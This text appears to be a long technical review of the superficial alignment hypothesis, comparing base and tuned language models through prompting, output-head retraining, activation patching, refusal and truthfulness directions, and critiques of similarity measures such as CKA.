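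Shifts in a few tokens can also affect whether an answer is correct. In the study of upstream dependence, forcing a tuned model to use a single token from the base model made it slightly less accurate on GSM8K. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves reasoning scores, substantially changes only a small fraction of next-token distributions. So a low count of shifted tokens doesn't show that a change is merely stylistic. It also doesn't show which layers changed, because a change in any layer can alter the first word.

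### Aligning a model with a prompt

If the base model can continue an assistant's answer, a suitable prompt might be enough to get it to start one. In a method called URIAL, Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, before each user's question. They wrote the examples in the style of a chat assistant, with an engaging opening, a list of points and a short summary, and included one careful response to a harmful request.

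GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded their safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Examples with plainly written answers brought Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18, so much of the improvement came from how the examples were written. Answers may also get higher grades for the style itself. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL does worse than instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models. Lin and colleagues also say that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still require tuning.

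URIAL prompts the base model with examples and changes no weights, so the base model must already be able to produce much of an assistant's manner. Attention in every layer can draw on the examples, so the prompt can change the hidden states from the first layer onwards, as training the bottom layer can but training only the top layer can't.

### Reasoning improves with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced judgements of chat quality with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require two steps. Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly according to a power law:

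P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but performance hadn't levelled off after a few hundred examples.

The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task:

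| Test | Trained on LIMA | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% |

When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the GSM8K problems, it chose the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because LIMA's evaluation relied on the same kind of comparison. The judge didn't always make this mistake. On two-step questions, it chose the task-trained model by 57% to 20%.

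Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. The strong correlation they report between total mistakes and reasoning errors in mathematics (r² = 0.98) adds little evidence, because reasoning errors are part of the total, each correlation covers only a few training sizes, and formatting errors correlated with the total almost as strongly (0.93).

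Higher accuracy doesn't always mean that the model has gained an ability. A base model might solve a problem in 1 of 20 attempts and a tuned model in 18 of 20, using the same method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can reach. Supervised training can expand what a model can reach if the demonstrations are good enough, while reinforcement learning may only make accessible behaviour more likely if it keeps the model close to its starting point. The accuracy curves can't distinguish these cases, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

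The curves also don't show which layers the improvement comes from. In the DiaBlo experiment, training the lower layers worked much better on GSM8K than training the upper ones, so there is little reason to expect the improvement to come from layers near the output.

### Adding facts after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy already tuned on older two-step questions, either fine-tuning each model on the events or putting the relevant event in the prompt.

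| Model and question | No new information | Fine-tuned on events | Event in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Reasoning-tuned, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Both models learned facts that weren't in the pretraining data. The two-step questions are the better test, because the fine-tuning data contained the direct questions. The results contradict a strict version of the third claim, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, and ordinary alignment data isn't designed to teach recent news.

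Reasoning training gave a small advantage for facts learned through fine-tuning, although the paper concludes that it helps a model absorb new knowledge. Fine-tuning on the events added 28 points to the reasoning-tuned model's two-step score and 25 points to the base model's. With the event in the prompt, the gains were 44 and 22 points, respectively. Reasoning training therefore mainly helped the model use information in the prompt. It also raised the direct score from 8% to 32% without teaching the model anything about the events, so the base model's low score must be partly due to how it answered.

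Tuning can also make knowledge less accessible. Lin and colleagues found that Mistral-7B with their prompt correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the official Instruct version answered that it had not. They also cite a case in which tuning a 13B LLaMA on one instruction dataset lowered its MMLU score from 42.5% to 30.3%. Neither result shows whether the model lost the facts or only stopped giving them in its answers.

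### What a new output head can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined superficial knowledge by its place in the network. They count a change as superficial if adjusting the output head can produce it while every transformer layer keeps its base weights. (This team is different from the one that traced sycophancy to attention heads.) For a final hidden state *h* from the base model, the new logits are:

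logits = (W + ΔW)*h*

They trained ΔW to match the tuned model's next-token probabilities on the same text by minimizing the KL divergence between the two predictions. This copies what the tuned model does without training on outside answers. Each table cell gives the results for the base model, the base model with the new head, and the official tuned model. TruthfulQA measures the share of answers that are both true and informative. The last column gives the share of answers to harmful requests that received the highest harmfulness rating from a GPT judge.

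| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% → 14.0% → 23.0% | 34% → 66% → 68% | 66% → 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% → 22.6% → 32.4% | 23% → 55% → 71% | 80% → 0% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4% → 27.7% → 44.0% | 33% → 64% → 75% | 92% → 12% → 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% → 67.0% → 72.3% | 40% → 65% → 74% | 29% → 0% → 0% |

The new head accounted for nearly all of the safety gain and reduced the toxicity score to zero in all four models. It accounted for 67% to 94% of the gain on TruthfulQA, but only 25% to 62% of the gain on GSM8K. A test of harmless requests would make the safety results more informative, because a model that refused everything would also score zero for harm.

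In one of the paper's math examples, about the total cost of several boxes of pastries, the base model added the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen there were. With the new head, it solved the problem correctly up to the final sum, $204 + $160 + $330, but gave $894 instead of $694. At that point the tuned model changed a single digit, from 8 to 6. The step-by-step layout, which looks like style, brought the model most of the way to the answer, and the remaining correction was to one token that carried content.

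The same study weakens the claim that a little data is enough. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 66% to 84%. URIAL lowered that share to 7%, but GSM8K accuracy with URIAL was only 4.9%.

The result means that the base model's last hidden state already contains enough information to choose a refusal. This agrees with the earlier finding that simple probes can detect harmful prompts in base models. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear correction that used only the scores of the base model's top-ranked tokens. When they applied the correction learned from the 7B models to Llama 2 13B, it eliminated the most harmful answers and raised GSM8K accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%.

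None of this shows that ordinary tuning stores refusals in the output head. With 131 million weights, the head in Llama 2 7B could imitate changes made elsewhere, and in the refusal experiments, the MLPs wrote more strongly. The gap on GSM8K suggests that tuning also changes something before the head. That change could be in any layer, including the last.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

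In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate has lacked a precise definition. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity becomes C(T, δ | θ). The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would probably be very long, but with a good base model it might need to contain only a prompt.

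Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or trained adapter weights. The length of each program, counting its code and data but not standard software libraries, is an upper limit on the complexity.

On GSM8K, the unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs didn't improve it substantially. For most experiments, the researchers used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before Olmo's developers added instruction data in midtraining, so that data can't explain the result.

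This is a reasonable reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. Performance can keep rising with more data even if a very short program provides most of that performance, and the new definition makes the target performance explicit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested training only the output head, as Chen and colleagues had done. On Olmo 3 7B, this method produced long programs with low accuracy. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to changes that a linear output layer can make.

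But the reply also changes the hypothesis. A 545-byte program that raises mathematics accuracy to 72.2% now supports the hypothesis whether the program affects format or reasoning. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because the definition sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be.

Some measurements suggest that the change is more than superficial. Before its official post-training, SmolLM3, a 3B model, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of a full 16-bit copy of its weights. Post-training raised the best score to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits then made little difference. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, so some of this improvement may be specific to the test.

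A short program can also change the whole network, as the update with 13 trained parameters does. Program length measures how much information a change requires, not which parts of the network it affects.

### Why a superficial change can begin in early layers

"Superficial" can mean that a change affects only style, that it requires little information, or that it happens near the output. The first two meanings don't imply the third. Suppose tuning teaches a model to answer in JSON when the user asks for it. A change in the last layer could make an opening brace more likely after every prompt. To do this only on request, that layer needs a signal that the user asked for JSON, and if the base model doesn't already provide one, tuning has to create it in an earlier layer.

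This is close to what happened with capital letters, where Weight Patching traced a purely visual format to neurons in shallow layers. DPO also improved chat answers far more when researchers trained the bottom layer than when they trained the top one. Late layers can matter for style too, since restoring Gemma's late base MLPs made its replies less like an assistant's. But a late MLP could in principle learn a new fact, so a change confined to the last layers wouldn't have to be stylistic.

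In Laubrock's judgement tasks, tuning altered weights in the early layers and changed how the model draws on the text when it processes the question, which affected the quality of the judgement as well as its format. In some models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, less information was available at the answer position after tuning. He concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how a model represents the text, but not for the model as a whole.

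## Are facts stored and retrieved in the same places after tuning?

"Knowledge stays fixed" can mean that a tuned model still recalls the same facts as its base model, that it stores them at the same layers and token positions, or that it uses them in the same way. Suppose a base model answers that Lionel Messi plays football. After tuning, it might no longer give this answer, or it might still give it but retrieve the fact through different layers. It might also retrieve the fact as before but respond differently when a prompt contains the false claim that he plays basketball.

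Simple facts are stored and retrieved in much the same layers and positions after tuning. Recall gets clearly worse in some models and hardly changes in others. Tuning most clearly changes how much models rely on a stored fact when the prompt contradicts it.

### Recalling the same facts

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) gave base and tuned models the same kind of unfinished sentence, such as "The area of X is". They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each of 100 questions and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct and how often at least one sample was.

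| Model | Most common answer: base → tuned | At least one sample: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% → 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% → 66% | 90% → 87% |

The paper's table labels the tuned figures in the last column as chat results, but its text attributes them to the completion prompt.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, but ten samples are too few to show that. A correct answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all ten about 60% of the time. However, the most common answer also got worse on the same kind of prompt, so the tuned weights do make these facts harder to recall.

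Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo lost much less, so this isn't a general effect of instruction tuning. The researchers also ran a more elaborate system on six kinds of facts and scored its performance from 0 to 1. Replacing the base weights with the tuned ones lowered the score by 0.085 in both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 in Mistral Nemo, and made no difference in Gemma 2 27B.

### Tracing a fact through the network

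Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether tuning moves facts to other layers or positions. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their Instruct versions and with versions that had only supervised tuning. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

1. They give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and ask whether it is true. Four solved examples come first. They record the hidden state at every layer and token.
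2. They do the same with a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. They run the false statement again, replacing one hidden state with the matching state from the true statement.
4. They measure how far the answer moves towards "TRUE", using log [P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)].

Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information is. Across seven datasets, including cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, the base and tuned maps correlated at 0.979 to 0.998 for the Llama models. They correlated at 0.968 to 0.999 for Mistral, apart from one failure at −0.08, where the SFT model tended to call false statements true. One of the datasets contained facts from the tuning data itself, and its maps were just as similar.

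Some of this similarity would appear in any model that can do the task. Near the input, replacing the subject's state is almost the same as changing the word "Seattle" to "Paris". After the last layer, replacing the final token's state gives exactly the answer to the true statement. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of their scale to zero, which makes large parts of the maps identical. The correlation between Llama and Mistral would be a useful baseline, because both have 32 layers and split the city statements into tokens in the same pattern.

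As with other patching, information may appear in a different place from the weights that store it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes earlier research that locates factual associations in the MLPs. It also finds that models learn to recall a fact and to recognize it at different points in training, so a map of where a model judges statements may not apply when it produces answers.

### Patching facts between models

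Du and colleagues then patched states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuned models keep the old representations of facts and develop new ones. The paper shows these results only as heat maps, without success rates, so it's hard to tell whether the tuned states represent facts in a new way or the base model answers less decisively.

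The success of base states can be consistent with Zhou's finding that tuned late layers lose about two-thirds of their effect when they receive base states. Zhou tested tokens on which the two models disagree, whereas both models have learned the answers to most of these statements.

### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

The researchers also compared truthfulness directions in the residual stream, each calculated as the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier using the base model's direction averaged 93.2% accuracy over six datasets, compared with 92.7% using the tuned model's own direction.

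The base direction could also flip the tuned model's judgements. If P is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for false statements before the intervention and P′ is the same difference afterwards, the effect is:

effect = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

A value of 1 means a complete flip. The base model's direction averaged 0.78 across flips both ways, and the tuned model's own direction averaged 0.76. Results for Mistral Instruct were similar. The researchers left out the Mistral SFT model because it performed at chance level, so the finding covers only models on which the method worked.

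Refusal carried over less well. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then removed it to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows the percentage of answers that opened with a refusal.

| Tuned model | Harmful prompts: unmodified / own direction removed / base direction removed | Harmless prompts: unmodified / own direction added / base direction added |
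|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99 / 79 / 99 | 1 / 100 / 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98 / 1 / 95 | 0 / 100 / 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 / 0 / 87 | 2 / 75 / 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85 / 4 / 13 | 3 / 68 / 27 |

The base direction had little effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. The paper also counts Qwen as a failure, although removing the base direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%.

The base Llama model may not have had a strong refusal direction to begin with, so poor transfer doesn't show that tuning replaced a working direction with a different one. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. The researchers also used a different prompt template and token position for the base model. Earlier work they cite found that a tuned model's refusal direction did work in the base model. Much of the machinery for refusing may therefore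 exist before tuning, even though harmful requests don't yet reliably trigger it.

To study confidence, the researchers looked at *entropy neurons*, neurons in the last MLP that make predictions more or less spread out with little effect on the ranking of the tokens. They picked ten in each model and compared five pairs of base and tuned models. In each pair, 8 to 10 of the neurons were the same. They conclude that these neurons can't explain why tuned models differ in confidence. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights may still become more active after tuning.

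### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Tuning can change a model's answers without changing its stored facts, because the answers also depend on other information, such as the prompt. Suppose some attention heads bring "football" from the model's memory to the last position and add 2 to its logit, while other heads copy "basketball" from the prompt and add 3. Considering only these two words, the model answers "basketball" 73% of the time. If tuning reduces the copying heads' contribution to 1.5 and leaves the stored fact unchanged, the model answers "football" 62% of the time.

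*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in three model families, using 764 to 870 prompts with one-token answers. Base and tuned models received the same plain text. The short prompts state one false sentence, then repeat its opening words for the model to complete: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The long prompts add several sentences of invented evidence. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim.

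| Family | Short form: base → tuned | Long form: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuned models rejected the short claim far more often but still accepted most of the longer passages. The second result is consistent with an earlier experiment, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

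Pandere and colleagues interpret the difference as scepticism towards unsupported claims. But the short form also encourages the model to repeat a sentence word for word, and tuning may just weaken that tendency. The long form ends with a question and "Answer:", as in a reading test, where a good answer should follow the passage. Putting the same question after the short claim would show how much of the difference comes from the evidence and how much from the format.

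### The same heads, but are they reweighted?

The researchers identified the heads involved by calculating how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model's output between the prompt's answer and the remembered one. They compared the ten heads that most favoured each answer before and after tuning. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, so each list of ten kept seven to nine of its heads on average. Between 81% and 100% of the important heads shared by the base and tuned models were in the upper half of the network, and the median depth of the important heads changed by at most two layers.

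Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the base models follow short false claims less often, by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. The drops in the tuned models were 10, 12 and 34 points, but these models had followed fewer false claims to begin with. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

The connections between components were less stable. Of the 50 most important connections, the base and tuned models shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that, for mathematics, connections changed two to three times as much as components.

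Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads rather than building a new circuit. They have good evidence that the heads are the same, but only indirect evidence that tuning changes their strength. On a scale from −1 (favours memory) to +1 (favours the prompt), the average head's score changed by only −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. These shifts seem too small to explain such a large change in behaviour, and Qwen's is in the wrong direction. They also didn't swap heads between models, so the heads may respond differently only because earlier layers changed their input.

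The sycophancy experiments provide more direct evidence of strengthening. Chen and colleagues found that the average effect of the ten strongest opinion-carrying heads in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.051 to 0.116 after tuning, while answer-retrieval heads barely changed.

### Strengthening an existing mechanism

In an earlier experiment, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues did move activations between models. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), studied how models keep track of information in a prompt. Each prompt described seven objects in labelled boxes, and the model had to name what one box contained. The researchers compared Llama-7B with its chat-tuned version, Vicuna, and with two versions tuned on arithmetic, Goat (with LoRA) and FLoat (with full fine-tuning).

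The study found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that locate the right object and fetch its name. It then tested the same 72 heads in all four models by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average and leaving the MLPs in place.

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

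The original 72 heads did better in the arithmetic models than in Llama, but they didn't account for all of the improvement. Separate searches found 175 heads in each arithmetic model, including roughly the original 72.

Prakash and colleagues then took the output of the heads that fetch the object's name in the models tuned on arithmetic and patched it into Llama-7B. This alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the tuned models' level, so the base model could use the stronger signal without further changes. The patch doesn't show that these heads' own weights had changed. Conversational tuning barely improved performance on the task, so the result is evidence about arithmetic training more than about alignment.

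### Facts that take several steps to retrieve

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall by teaching a model to search its memory in steps. To identify a medical code, for example, a model can first recall its chapter, then a narrower range of codes, then the exact procedure. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan et al., 2025) compared instruction-tuned models with related reasoning models. On medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when answering directly, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. Telling V3 to work through the hierarchy raised its score to 71.7%, so it already had much of the knowledge it failed to recall when answering directly.

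These models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts that it couldn't recall, then tested it on common facts of other kinds that it also couldn't recall. Recall of the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.96% after supervised training on the same data. Since the test facts weren't in the training data, the model must have become better at retrieving facts it had already stored. Tuning can also add facts, as the experiments with recent news events showed.

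The evidence from hidden states is weaker. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine similarity between base and Instruct states was 0.966 for questions about medical codes and 0.976 for statements containing the answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning changes how models process questions but leaves stored facts intact, though a difference of 0.01 can't support that conclusion by itself.

The tests of true statements and prompt conflicts used short prompts, simple answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of them trained with long reinforcement learning for reasoning. They therefore provide little evidence about abilities that depend on writing out many steps. A reasoning model could retrieve each fact at the same layers as its base model and still solve new problems, because it has learned which fact to retrieve next.

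Tests that need only a few steps can favour a model that does worse on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues asked V3 and R1 for the path connecting two patent codes through their hierarchy. On paths of two links, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 was ahead from four links onwards, and by 0.107 at six, though each length had only 20 questions.

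## Why do weight, similarity and transplant measurements disagree?

Different methods can identify different layers of the same model and all be correct, because they measure different things. Their rankings can differ even in a model with only two weights.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model multiplies its input *x* by one weight in layer 1 and another in layer 2:

output = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x*

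The input is 1. Before tuning, *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 10, so the output is 10. Tuning raises *w*₁ to 1.1 and *w*₂ to 10.5, and the output becomes 11.55.

| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight change | 0.1 | 0.5 | Layer 2 |
| Relative weight change | 10% | 5% | Layer 1 |
| Difference in the hidden state after the layer | 10% | 15.5% | Layer 2 |
| Gain from putting the tuned layer into the base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | Layer 1 |
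| Loss from putting the base layer into the tuned model | 1.05 | 0.55 | Layer 1 |

Layer 2 has the larger absolute change, but transplanting layer 1 into the base model has twice the effect of transplanting layer 2. The hidden state differs more after layer 2 because the state there also includes the change from layer 1, much as changes accumulate in a residual stream.

The two transplants into the base model add 1.0 and 0.5, while full tuning adds 1.55. The missing 0.05 is the product of the two weight changes, 0.1 × 0.5. It appears only when both weights change, so it belongs to neither layer alone. The losses from transplants into the tuned model total 1.60, because each one includes the 0.05. Averaging each layer's gain and loss gives 1.025 and 0.525, which add up to 1.55 only because the average splits the shared 0.05 equally.

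In this example, the shared part is 9% of layer 2's effect in the tuned model. In the general-purpose assistants Zhou tested, the equivalent interaction was about two-thirds of the late layers' effect, so the direction of a transplant can matter far more than it does here.

Cosine similarity and CKA would not detect the change. Over a range of inputs, the tuned states are exactly 1.1 times the base states after layer 1 and 1.155 times after layer 2. Uniform scaling does not affect either score, so both would be 1 at both layers.

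### Weight change multiplied by sensitivity

Weight change leaves out sensitivity, which is how much the output moves for each unit of change in a weight. In the base model, any increase in *w*₁ raises the output by 10 times as much, because layer 2 multiplies it by 10. An increase in *w*₂ raises the output only by the same amount, because the input to layer 2 is 1. Multiplying each change by its sensitivity gives the transplant effects:

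Layer 1: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

Layer 2: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The same holds to first order in a network of any size. If F is some measure of the output and the sum runs over every weight *p* in layer *l*, then:

effect of layer *l* ≈ Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ

Sun and colleagues used this approximation to score neurons, with F as the similarity to an instruction direction. They also used their component scores to decide how to merge several specialized models, and reported the best overall average performance across the combinations they tested. This is some independent evidence that the scores identify useful changes.

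Including sensitivity also corrects for rescaled weights. Suppose we multiply *w*₁ by 10 and divide *w*₂ by 10 in both models. Tuning now moves *w*₁ from 10 to 11 and *w*₂ from 1 to 1.05, and the outputs are the same as before. By absolute change, layer 1 now changes more than layer 2, where before it changed less. But the sensitivities are now 1 and 10, so the products of change and sensitivity are still 1.0 and 0.5.

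Relative change is unaffected by this rescaling and also ranks the layers correctly here, because the model is a simple chain of multiplications in which a 1% increase in either weight raises the output by 1%. A transformer layer instead adds its result to the residual stream. If that addition is small, or later layers make little use of it, the layer's weights could change by 10% with hardly any effect. Billa's equal-step runs had mixed results, which also shows that equal relative changes can have very different effects.

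The direction of the change matters too. If two weights have sensitivities of 2 and −2 and both increase by 0.3, their effects cancel. The Frobenius norm counts both changes in full. For a whole layer, the first-order effect is:

‖Δθ‖ · ‖∂F/∂θ‖ · cos(angle between them)

A layer's weights can therefore change a lot with almost no effect on a particular behaviour, if the change is nearly at right angles to the directions that affect that behaviour. The result also depends on the choice of F, so a layer may matter for refusals but not for mathematics.

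The approximation is less reliable for large changes because tuning one layer alters the sensitivity of the others. In the example, the sensitivities at the tuned weights are 10.5 and 1.1, which give the losses of 1.05 and 0.55 in the table.

### Similar weight changes with unequal effects

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found a clear mismatch between weight changes and their effects in a 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one SFT checkpoint to solve competitive programming problems. Under the most lenient reward, a program only had to pass tests with small inputs. Under the strictest, it had to pass every test, including those with inputs so large that a slow program times out.

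Models trained with the lenient reward produced more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, while those trained with the strict reward produced more wrong answers. Both kinds of model solved nearly the same share of hard problems.

Zheng and colleagues then subtracted the weights of a model trained on few tests from those of one trained on many. A perfectly even change would put 1.56% of the total squared difference in each layer. Counting from 0, layers 2 to 63 were all close to this figure, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it, and only layers 0 and 1 were clearly below it. The change was also spread out within each layer, where the ten strongest directions accounted for just 10% to 19% of the squared difference.

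The researchers built some hybrids by taking the layers below a chosen point from one model and the rest from the other, and built others by swapping blocks in the middle. They measured how far each hybrid's number of timeouts moved from one model's towards the other's.

| Layers exchanged | Share of layers | Share of the difference in timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | Very little |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | About half |
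| 16–47 | 50% | All, or slightly more |
| 48–63 | 25% | Very little |

Exchanging the first or last quarter of the layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six. Elsewhere in the paper, models trained with the most lenient and strictest rewards differ by about 50 to 70. If the hybrid tests were of similar size, six timeouts would be around a tenth of that difference, so these layers may have a small effect that the experiment couldn't measure well.

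Layers 24 to 31 therefore account for roughly an eighth of the squared weight change but about half of the effect on timeouts. By the first-order formula, either timeouts are more sensitive to these layers' weights, or the changes to those weights are better aligned with the directions that affect timeouts. AdamW may help explain why the weight change is spread evenly across layers, since it can move a layer with small gradients as far as the others.

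This study compares two trained models rather than a base model and its tuned version. Both started from the same SFT checkpoint and were trained on the same kind of problem, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever they learned in common. Reinforcement learning could have made the same important changes to the first 16 layers of both models, and the comparison would miss them. The result is strong evidence that the size of a weight change can be a poor predictor of its effect, but it doesn't show where alignment tuning as a whole has its effect.

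### Important components may not need to change

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* describes another kind of mismatch. The researchers fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, then used edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how strongly each connection between components affects the answer.

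The components on the 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of task performance. They were concentrated in certain layers, but mostly not the ones whose attention or hidden states had changed most.

The two measurements needn't agree, because edge attribution patching tests what the tuned model uses, including abilities it had before tuning. For a sentiment task, the researchers masked the words that revealed the sentiment and estimated which connections accounted for the resulting change in output. Removing the input from the two-weight model would likewise reduce its output from 11.55 to 0, although only 1.55 of that comes from tuning. An important component may have needed little change because it already worked well enough, as seems to be true of the layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't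 show that the changed layers have no effect.

### CKA can fall while the function stays the same

CKA compares the arrangement of many states, so a few that move far from the rest can dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how low it can go. Take *n* centred states and an identical copy, then move one state *z* in the copy farther and farther away. CKA approaches:

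1/(*n* − 1) · ‖*z*‖² / (average squared length of the states) · √*d*

Here *d* is the effective number of dimensions the states spread across. With 1,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and a state *z* of typical length, the limit is about 0.01. The other 999 states are identical in the two sets.

Such a shift may make no difference to the network, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights map the direction of the shift to zero. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues also shifted the states of all the images in one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell rapidly towards 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort the states with over 90% accuracy both before and after the shift.

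They also trained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its answers the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they maximized the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they minimized it. They could also make the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%.

Layers can also have high CKA similarity when their features differ. The early layers of three image classifiers had similar states by CKA, although one classifier was trained on correct labels, one on random labels and one not at all. The layers' image filters looked very different and weren't equally useful.

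Davari and colleagues created most of these cases deliberately, and they say that some may not arise in many applications. They recommend using CKA alongside other measures. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites tests on BERT and image classifiers in which CKA and Procrustes distance tracked differences in behaviour better than older measures based on canonical correlation. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, and that one version of CKA could differ considerably from the similarity found by joining parts of two image classifiers.

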